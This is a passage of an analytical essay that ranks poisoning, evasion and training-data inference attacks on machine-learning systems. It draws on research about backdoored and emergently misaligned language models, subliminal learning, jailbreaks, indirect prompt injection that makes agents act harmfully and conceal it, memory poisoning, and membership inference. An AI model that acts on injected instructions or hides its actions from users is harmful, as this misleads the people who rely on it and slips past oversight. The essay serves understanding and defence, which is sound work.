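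Triggers also seem to reduce the amount of poisoned data needed to attack language models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) compares several attacks on fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model for a particular purpose. One attack used a chosen topic as its trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 64–72% of the time, and the planted behaviour appeared in at most 1.5% of the comparison cases outside the topic. An attack with no trigger, with 10% of the data poisoned, made the models refuse harmless requests 24–27% of the time and insert the attacker's content only 4–7.4% of the time. The attacks had different goals, so the trigger may not explain the whole gap.

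### Model poisoning

An attacker who can change weights or updates has even less need to solve the bilevel problem. In federated learning, the central server typically averages the changes that participants send. With 100 participants, each change counts for 1% of the average, and by the same arithmetic as for the planted readings, a malicious participant can cancel this dilution by sending a change 100 times as large.

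The server can limit the size of each update or discard updates that look unusual. Vassilev and colleagues report that determined attackers can design updates that get past such rules. Limiting update size and adding differential privacy help somewhat but usually reduce accuracy. To lower a federated model's general accuracy, an attacker usually has to control a large share of the participants. Planting a backdoor takes a smaller share, but most backdoors fade if the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly.

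An attacker can avoid the averaging by tampering with weights that other people download. They publish a model, or replace one in storage, and can take their time testing the backdoor beforehand. They don't need the original training data. In the TrojanNN attack, the attacker works backwards from a trained network to find a suitable trigger, then retrains the network on substitute data. Other attackers alter the network's structure or the random choices made during training. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained pretrained models and found that the process would often have let an attacker substitute a backdoored one. Vassilev and colleagues still list resistance to this kind of supply-chain attack as a critical open problem.

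### The argument and its premises

The case for ranking training-time attacks first rests on five premises, and they don't hold equally well for every kind of poisoning:

| Premise | Backdoors | Targeted poisoning | Availability poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One intervention reaches every user and every derived model | Yes, but it stays inactive without the trigger | Only the chosen inputs suffer | Yes, until someone notices |
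| The effect persists without further access | Usually, less so in federated learning | Until retraining | Until retraining |
| Tests on clean data miss it | Yes, if they measure overall accuracy | Usually | No |
| The attacker chooses the behaviour | Yes | Yes, for a few inputs | Only that the model gets worse |
| Repair may mean retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The claim about reach is partly right. A backdoor reaches everyone who uses the poisoned model, and it may also reach people who build on it. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the final layers of their backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. So the backdoor carried over, but in a weaker form that only lowered accuracy. When Gu and colleagues multiplied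 the weights feeding the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before release, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

A backdoor does harm only when its trigger appears. If the trigger is a sticker, someone has to put one on every sign, which is about as much work as an evasion attack that uses stickers. The case for ranking training-time attacks first is much stronger when the trigger is a topic or situation that comes up by itself. Users then activate the backdoor without knowing it, and the attacker needs no access to their inputs.

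Training-time attacks persist because they change the model's weights, which stay changed until someone alters them again. Further training does alter them, but experiments differ on whether it removes the planted behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that standard safety training could leave a language model's backdoor in place, whereas backdoors in federated learning have faded with further training.

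The best-supported premise is that ordinary tests miss backdoors. It follows from the mathematics of unused directions, and BadNets and later experiments largely support it. It is also the premise that fails most clearly for availability poisoning, whose purpose is to lower accuracy. If ordinary tests can detect an attack, the defender usually finds and fixes the problem, so wide reach and persistence matter much less. An attack on a system that retrains every night can still do a lot of damage before morning, but that is a reason to monitor the system closely, not to rank the attack above all others.

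Poisoning and evasion can both aim for a particular wrong answer, but poisoning gives the attacker more choice of trigger. An adversarial sticker has to exploit weaknesses the network already has, while a backdoor attacker can choose almost any pattern, including one that nobody would find odd. Gu and colleagues add that backdoors would probably remain a threat even if somebody solved the problem of adversarial examples, because a network is supposed to recognise particular features and treat them specially. This suggests that defences against evasion won't also stop backdoors.

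Deleting the poisoned examples does not repair a model that has already trained on them. The developer has to find them and retrain, which is cheap for a spam filter and very expensive for a large language model. Someone who has only downloaded the weights can't do this at all. Vassilev and colleagues list cheaper options, such as pruning the network or fine-tuning it on clean data, but the owner first has to know that the model has been poisoned.

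All five premises are about how bad a successful attack would be, not how likely an attack is to succeed. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. If outsiders can reach a system's inputs every day but can almost never reach its training data, one could accept the whole argument and still expect prompt injection to do more harm overall. The argument does support a ranking by the damage a successful attack would do, with backdoors and tampered weights at the top and availability poisoning lower down.

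### When narrow training data changes behaviour broadly

Recent work on language models seems to strengthen the case, since a small amount of bad training data can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven, with some test questions bringing it out much more than others.

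An attacker would rarely control a whole fine-tuning set, so it matters whether bad data still does harm when mixed with good data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the insecure-code examples. With 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5% insecure code.

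An experiment with recipes gave a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes without fish gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The model's score on a standard test of truthfulness didn't fall. Further training didn't reliably remove the misalignment. A model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

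This is good evidence that standard tests can miss the effects of bad training data. It also suggests that an attacker might get a backdoor without designing a trigger, since any resemblance to the bad examples can act as one. But nobody in these experiments chose the specific bad behaviours that emerged, so emergent misalignment does not support the premise that the attacker chooses the behaviour. An attacker who wants a model to approve a fraudulent invoice gains little from one that sometimes praises Nazis, and such answers may attract attention. The researchers also controlled all the fine-tuning data, and a reviewer could recognise insecure code and poisonous recipes as bad.

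Subliminal learning is more worrying because the training data can look harmless. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, so a reviewer who read all the training data would have seen nothing else. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's.

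Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be fragile. LoRA is a method of fine-tuning that uses less computation by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on, whose "rank" limits how complex the change can be. In one experiment, the teacher model favored wolves. Before training, the student, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training with Qwen's usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When Nief and colleagues left out the system prompt during testing, the rank-32 figure dropped to 12.9%. Using a different system prompt in both training and testing raised the figure to as high as 97.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of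 the weights instead of using LoRA, and they didn't find it in Meta's Llama 3.1.

To use this channel, an attacker would therefore have to know or guess the victim's fine-tuning method, its rank and the system prompt. Nief and colleagues do warn that someone might exploit it to hide signals in training data, and LoRA is common enough to make that possible. Their results also don't settle the important case of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models.

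## The case for ranking evasion first

Evasion requires only the ability to send a finished model an input, which most deployed models accept from strangers, while poisoning requires some control over training. People who rank evasion first can concede that a backdoor does more damage once it is in place. They argue that an attacker can try evasion on any deployed model, immediately and as often as necessary, and that defences against it have a poor record. This case has become more persuasive as developers have let language models act on people's behalf, although the best models also became harder to fool during 2026.

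### Finding a misleading input

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on a fixed set of examples. An evasion attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts one input to raise the loss. Given an input x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for the change r that will

maximise L(θ, x + r, y), with no element of r larger than ε

where L is the loss, θ is the finished weights and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. For a photograph, ε might be a few brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice.

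The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the original input and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each element of the input changes. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and α is the size of the step. The projection Π pulls back any element that has moved more than ε from its original value. This version increases the loss, but the method is called "descent" because an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss on that answer instead. Vassilev and colleagues describe the minimising version.

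Take a spam filter with two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: x₁ for suspicious words and x₂ for ordinary business words. Its score is 2x₁ − 3x₂, and positive scores mean spam. A message at (0.7, 0.3) scores 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, so the filter blocks it. Suppose the spammer can change each feature by at most 0.15 without spoiling the sales pitch, and moves in steps of 0.08. Raising the loss here means lowering the score, so x₁ goes down and x₂ goes up:

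- The first step reaches (0.62, 0.38), which scores 0.10. The filter still blocks the message.
- The second step would reach (0.54, 0.46), but that is 0.16 from the start, so the projection pulls it back to (0.55, 0.45). The score is now 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the message gets through.

Against a linear classifier, the best attack changes every feature by the full ε and shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here the shift is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, and any ε above 0.1 would have been enough. The sum grows with the number of features, which helps to explain why images are so vulnerable. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each has a weight of size 0.01, changing every number by 0.001 can move the score by about 1.5. In an ordinary picture the positive and negative contributions largely cancel, but the attacker chooses the direction of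 each change so that they all push the score the same way.

Neural networks aren't linear, so the gradient changes as the input moves. This is why PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

The limit on r is partly a convention among researchers. It guarantees that the right answer hasn't changed, so any new answer must be a mistake. Real attackers care about the size of the change only if somebody will look at the input.

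### Attacks from the outside

PGD needs the model's gradients, which an ordinary user doesn't have but can estimate if the model returns a confidence score. In the spam filter, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, so the weight on x₁ is 2. One more query gives the other weight. Doing this for each number in the colour picture would take more than 150,000 queries per step, so practical attacks use more efficient searches. Some attacks need only the model's final answer. They start from an input that the model gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original, staying on the wrong side of the boundary. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

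An attacker can also develop the attack mostly on another model. In a transfer attack, they train a substitute, compute adversarial examples on it with full access to its gradients, and send them to the target. Some attackers train the substitute on the target's answers to their queries, while others train several substitutes without querying the target. Researchers used a substitute to get past the email protection of Proofpoint, a security company. Transfer works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, though it works better against some targets than others.

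A universal perturbation is a single change that causes mistakes on most inputs. The attacker computes it over a sample of inputs, adding to it a little at a time until it works on most of them. It also tends to work on networks with different designs, and once someone has found it, anyone can copy it. These properties weaken a common objection to ranking evasion highly, which is that each success affects only one output.

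Physical attacks have to survive a camera. An attacker who prints a pattern cannot control the distance, angle or lighting, so they look for one that works on average:

maximise the average of L(θ, t(x + r), y) over many transformations t

where each t imitates a different viewpoint or other change in conditions. With printed spectacle frames, researchers avoided facial recognition or passed as somebody else. With black and white stickers, another group made a classifier misread road signs. Systems that locate objects in a scene are harder to attack, because the pattern has to fool the detector in many overlapping regions at different scales.

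In some fields the altered input must also still work, as when malware has to run or network traffic has to be valid. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which methods designed for images produced infeasible examples in this setting. This requirement limits mathematical attacks more than evasion as a whole, because real fraudsters and phishers have succeeded with wigs, masks and cropped images.

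### From adversarial examples to prompt injection

The main forms of evasion against language models are jailbreaks, in which a user's prompt gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, and indirect prompt injection. As with adversarial examples, the attacker searches for an input that makes a trained model misbehave, and needs no access to training.

However, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, distinguish jailbreaks, which seek unauthorised outputs, from adversarial attacks, which seek incorrect ones. A successful jailbreak may produce an accurate answer, which is dangerous because it is accurate.

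There is also no requirement that the attacker's changes be small. The owner of a web page can fill it with as much text as they like, and a jailbreak can run to several pages. It isn't clear how to measure the change, either. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack that replaces a forbidden word with a picture of it made of keyboard characters. Chatbots that refused the plain word answered the drawing, although the two prompts have the same meaning and differ only in how they are written. A defence that guarantees correct answers within a certain distance of a normal input, as randomised smoothing does for images, therefore offers little protection here.

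Mathematical methods also help the attacker less with text, because it is made of separate words and symbols and can't be nudged by 0.001. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that one well-known gradient method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long. People who experiment with wording routinely do better. This is reassuring for defenders worried about automation, but it also means that attackers don't need mathematics.

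The largest difference is that language models are meant to follow instructions in their input, while image classifiers are not. Prompt injection exploits this. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with queries that keep commands and data apart, whatever the data contains. David C argues that language models have no such separation to enforce, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. If a job applicant hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV, a recruiter's model may follow it.

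David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with powers that an outsider can talk it into misusing. David C advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use for a language model. This is a strong position for a national security agency to publish, but it does not show that prompt injection is worse than poisoning, because developers can't prove that a model is free of backdoors either.

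### The record of defences

Researchers have been breaking defences against evasion for years. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial images and another that defeated thirteen defences. Many of these defences had passed tests against known attacks but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind.

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found the same pattern with language models. They adapted attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attackers had success rates near zero against most of the defences, but most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two defences that use extra instructions to keep the model on its task had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of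 attacks, but the adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters they tested still let through 71%.

On a selection of tasks from a contest with more than 500 participants, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants, taken together, succeeded every time. Some real attackers are as patient as the participants, but the comparison is between one program and the best result from a crowd.

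These numbers show that the defences can fail, but they don't measure how much effort an attacker needs to defeat them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a large amount of computing power and, in the filter tests, access to the filter's confidence scores. They think filters are still worth having because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. They also note that researchers have repeatedly broken defences against poisoning, backdoors and membership inference. The poor record of evasion defences is therefore a reason to worry about evasion, but a weaker reason to rank it above the other attacks.

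Training a model on known attacks is an obvious remedy, but it often disappoints. For images it gives meaningful protection only when the developer searches for the worst permitted change during training, which amounts to solving

minimise over θ the average of [the maximum over permitted r of L(θ, x + r, y)]

and even then only against the kind of change used in the search. Nobody can write down the set of permitted changes for text. A developer who trains on a fixed list of injections is therefore preparing for attacks like those on the list. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times over.

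### What current models withstand

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public contest in attacking AI agents, together with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from late 2025. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and not reveal it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, they had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent messages.

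Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate as participants kept trying. Even so, across 37 scenarios and about 12,000 attempts, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker usually has to guess both. But the rates also leave out harmful actions from attacks that failed to meet other conditions, such as concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate.

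Anthropic's published figures for later models show how much results depend on the setting and the number of tries. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for its successors, drawing on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Setting | Result for the attacker |
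|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding task | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Web browsing | 0% across 129 scenarios |

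The second row supports the claim that retrying works, but less strongly than it seems to. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts with probability

1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ ≈ 86%

The success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%. Attacks must succeed quickly on some tasks and almost never on others, so an attacker who has failed fifty times on a task should expect a lower chance of success on the next attempt than on the first.

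Opus 5's result for web browsing is impressive and seriously challenges the assumption that prompt injection always works eventually, but it doesn't show that the problem is gone. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, an agent that fell for 1% of such attacks would still get through all 129 unharmed about 27% of the time, and attackers don't choose their methods at random. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that same July, including the browser extension Claude for Chrome.

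Progress hasn't been steady either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. In September, Anthropic reported that the successor model, Mythos 5.1, was its most robust so far on an external injection benchmark.

Models have also become harder to jailbreak, but weaknesses remain. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to get Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 to help with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising the request hardly ever worked. The best adaptive method, which tries many branches of a conversation and pursues the promising ones, got Opus 4.8 to help with 11.5% of the requests, or about 900.

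### Logs, limits and short sessions

Those who rank poisoning higher can reply that an evasion attack passes through the defender's own system, where the operator can log and filter each input and limit how many a single account may send. A cap of 100 queries a day would stretch a 1,000-query attack over ten days. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed calls to an agent's tools may give the operator an early warning. A poisoned web page, by contrast, may go unnoticed among billions of others until the model is finished.

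This reply holds up quite well when the attacker has to experiment on the target, but less well for transfer attacks, where the attacker can develop the attack on another model and send only the final version. Limits on user accounts also don't stop indirect injection, where the attacker has no account and the victim's own agent fetches the malicious text. The drawback for the attacker is that they may never learn whether a failed attempt came close.

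Attacks from Gray Swan's contest transferred easily from strong models to weak ones but hardly at all in the other direction. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on other models, those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL, a model with public weights, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who wants to break one of the most robust models may therefore have to practise on a robust model, and those generally run on servers where the developer can watch. This gives defenders of robust models some help that operators of weaker models don't have.

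Universal attacks are a harder test. One template in the contest, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. One participant supplied all 63 successful attacks in this group. Once a template like this is public, later attackers need little experimentation and may leave only one suspicious entry each in the logs. Developers can block the published wording, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always rephrase.

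Another reply is that the harm from evasion is often confined to one session. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, whereas a poisoned model carries its fault into every conversation. This is a good reason to rank a jailbreak that yields one rude answer below a backdoor. It is a much weaker reason when the target is an agent, because closing the session does not restore a deleted file or reverse a payment. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that an agent may open files, retrieve passwords, run code or move money before a human reviewer can intervene. Reviewing afterwards is also difficult, because agents' activity logs can be long and complicated, and a successfully hidden attack leaves nothing odd in the final answer.

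Some injections also outlast the session, because many agents keep notes about a user's preferences and past tasks. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant read a web page with hidden text and stored a fake booking provider as a trusted fact. The assistant recommended the provider when the user later asked for travel advice. Forcepoint calls this "memory poisoning", but it is a test-time attack because the model's weights don't change. Its effect persists, as with poisoning, but the owner can remove it by deleting the bad note.

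The harm an injection can do depends mainly on what the developer has allowed the agent to do. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) cites Forcepoint's view that a browser assistant limited to summarising pages is low-risk, while one that can send emails or make payments is a valuable target. One design rule, described in SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, allows an agent at most two of three things: reading untrusted material, reaching sensitive systems, and changing anything outside itself. David C favours a similar rule, under which reading a stranger's email temporarily limits the agent to the power the stranger has. Both rules should work even when the attack fools the model. But they also remove much of what makes agents useful, since people want an assistant that can read their mail, look things up and act on what it finds.

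These restrictions also limit the damage from a backdoored agent, so they do little to support either ranking. They do show that evasion belongs near the top for agents that have broad powers and read text from strangers, and much lower for a classifier whose mistakes somebody checks.

### A backdoor and an adversarial example compared

A backdoor and an adversarial example can look the same at the moment of attack. The Post-it note in the BadNets experiments and the black and white stickers in a physical evasion attack both made a trained model misread a road sign.

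A poisoner can create the weakness that an evader has to find. Gu and colleagues trained their network to respond to a yellow square, while the researchers with the stickers had to search for a pattern that worked, with no guarantee that a convenient one existed. In the two-feature spam filter, the evader can't change the weights and so can shift the score by at most 5ε. A poisoner can add a third weight of −4 for an odd phrase. Adding that phrase to the blocked message then lowers its score from 0.5 to −3.5, with every other word unchanged.

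Creating the weakness gives the poisoner a more reliable attack, and one that almost nobody else can use, since other people don't know the trigger. Anyone else who looks can find the weakness an evader exploits, and the same attack may work on models from other companies, whereas a planted trigger normally works only on the poisoned model and perhaps on models derived from it.

A defender may find it hard to tell a backdoor from a universal perturbation, which nobody planted, because in both cases a small pattern can make a model give the same wrong answer on most inputs. Removing the pattern's effect is worthwhile either way, but only a backdoor means that someone has tampered with the data, the code or the weights, and may have left other triggers behind.

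Poisoning is most useful to an attacker when models have few natural weaknesses. An attacker with a template that works on nine models has little reason to spend months trying to get examples into training data. If developers keep reducing the success rate of prompt injection, poisoning will become relatively more attractive, at least to attackers who can reach the training process.

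## The case for ranking training-data inference first

Unlike poisoning and evasion, which make a model misbehave, training-data inference works on a model that behaves as its developer intended, and it can harm people who have never used the model or heard of it. The case for ranking it first is strongest when a model has trained on a small set of sensitive records, such as hospital files. The case is much weaker for a single document in the training data of a large language model, where even very expensive attacks usually fail. Text that occurs many times in the training data is easier to recover, and researchers have extracted nearly complete books from commercial chatbots.

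### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model and flips a coin. On heads, the challenger gives the attacker a record from the training set, and on tails a fresh record from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must guess how the coin landed.

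In statistical terms, the attacker is choosing between two hypotheses about where the model came from. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, an old result in statistics, gives the best way to choose. For any rate of false positives the attacker will accept, the test that catches the most members compares this ratio with a threshold:

Λ = p(model | record in training set) / p(model | record not in training set)

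Nobody can compute these probabilities for all the weights of a neural network. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the model with a single number, its loss on the record. The attacker then needs to know only what losses to expect in each case, and can find out by training shadow models, which imitate the target. Shokri and colleagues had trained a classifier on the outputs of their shadow models. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, uses them more directly:

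1. Draw many data sets from the same source as the target's training data and train a shadow model on each, with the record in half of the data sets and not in the other half.
2. Get each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, which raw losses don't.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that didn't.
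4. Query the target, convert its confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

Suppose the first curve has a mean of 5, the second a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The target gives the record's label 99.6% confidence, which converts to about 5.5. Then

Λ = e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e³ ≈ 20

so this confidence is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training set. Only about 0.6% of models that hadn't trained on the record would give a value this high. An attacker who will accept false positives only 0.1% of the time has to set the threshold at about 6.1, and will then catch about 14% of members like this one.

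The shadow models correct for some records being easier to classify than others. A model may classify a clear photograph of a ship with high confidence even though it was not in the training set, and a blurred one with low confidence even though it was. A simpler attack labels every record with a low loss a member, so it wrongly includes easy records that were not used in training. Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that the picture was not in the training set, but that information is rarely useful to an attacker.

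### Why average accuracy misleads

Until then, researchers had mostly judged these attacks by their accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show what this measure hides. One attack identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Another is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

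They therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack correctly identifies when it mislabels very few non-members as members. They re-ran earlier attacks and measured them this way, including one by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about unusual records. CIFAR-100 is an image collection similar to CIFAR-10, but with 100 kinds of object instead of ten.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: members caught at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: members caught at 0.1% false positives |
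|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss means member | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest accuracy in the table but catches more members than either of the two above it.

To see why false positives matter so much, suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients in a city of a million people. An attack that catches 60% of members and wrongly flags 40% of non-members is 60% accurate, but run on the whole city, it would flag 600 patients and about 400,000 other people. An attack as good as LiRA on CIFAR-10 would flag 84 patients and about 1,000 others. That is far fewer false positives, but about twelve in every thirteen people flagged would still not be patients. If the attacker starts with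 a shortlist of 2,000 people, half of them patients, the same attack flags 84 patients and one other person. Membership inference is therefore most dangerous when the attacker already has a good reason to suspect that someone is in the training data.

Besides queries, LiRA also requires data resembling the target's, a confidence score from the target and a lot of computing. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, which took about six minutes each to train, or 26 hours in all. A version that needs less computing trains only models that haven't seen the record, which the attacker can do in advance. Its detection rate was at most 20% lower at 0.1% false positives. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that experts still widely regard LiRA as the best black-box attack at very low false-positive rates, and that access to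 the model's internals adds little. LiRA's success rises with the ratio of the model's test loss to its training loss, so developers can roughly estimate the risk without running the attack.

### Membership, attributes, properties and whole records

A membership attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker has most of a record and tries to infer a missing field, such as whether a person is married. Reconstruction recovers part or all of a record that the attacker doesn't have. Verbatim extraction is the language-model version of reconstruction, in which a prompt gets the model to output training text word for word.

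Property inference reveals something about the training set as a whole. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on logs from computers that handled bitcoin, which could reveal whether the machines had been patched against two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. That would help someone planning to break into them. The term "model inversion" is less settled. Carlini and colleagues use it for recovering the general features of a class, while Oualha (2025), in *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence*, uses it for reconstructing individual records.

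*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership inference the most general form of leakage. Anyone who extracts a record from a model also learns that the record was in the training set, so a defence that prevented all membership inference would also prevent extraction. Learning that a record was in the training set, however, doesn't reveal anything more about what the record contains.

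### Harm to people outside the system

Nobody can undo a leak, and a model that resists attacks at release may still leak later, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can try better attacks on them years later. Carlini and colleagues warn that training methods which seemed private under earlier attacks might fail against LiRA. But a hijacked agent can also do permanent harm, so permanence is a reason to rank inference high but doesn't by itself justify ranking it first.

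The people harmed have few ways to protect themselves. A patient whose file went into a training set can't inspect the model, limit who queries it or choose a more careful supplier. The patient and the operator may never find out about the attack, since LiRA can work with one ordinary-looking query per record.

Data-protection law adds a risk for the developer. Oualha lists the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the US health-privacy law HIPAA and similar laws in California and China, and notes that violations can bring substantial fines. The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data deleted. As with poisoned examples, deleting someone's file doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it, and retraining a large language model may take months. The developer can instead divide the data among many smaller models and retrain only those that used the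 deleted record, but has to plan for this from the start. A successful membership test might help someone show that a model still carries traces of their data after a deletion request. Whether the leak itself breaks the law probably depends on what the record reveals and how the developer obtained it.

The main weakness of this case is that revealing membership alone does harm only when belonging to the data set is itself sensitive. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example, a drug-dosing model whose training data all comes from people with the same illness. Membership is usually not sensitive when the training set is a large share of the public web, because learning that a language model trained on somebody's blog reveals almost nothing about the blogger. Some of the practitioners in the 2022 survey who dismissed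 the attack for this reason were probably right.

The people who run membership inference on language models are often not attackers. Authors want to know whether a company trained on their books, and evaluators want to know whether the answers to a test were in a model's training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after finding that leading models could reproduce its solutions almost word for word.

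### How well membership inference works on language models

Early results on language models looked impressive because of a mistake in how researchers built their tests. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. Articles from different years differ in subject and wording. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only which words an article contained. Without using the language model, it caught 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best attack proposed on that benchmark.

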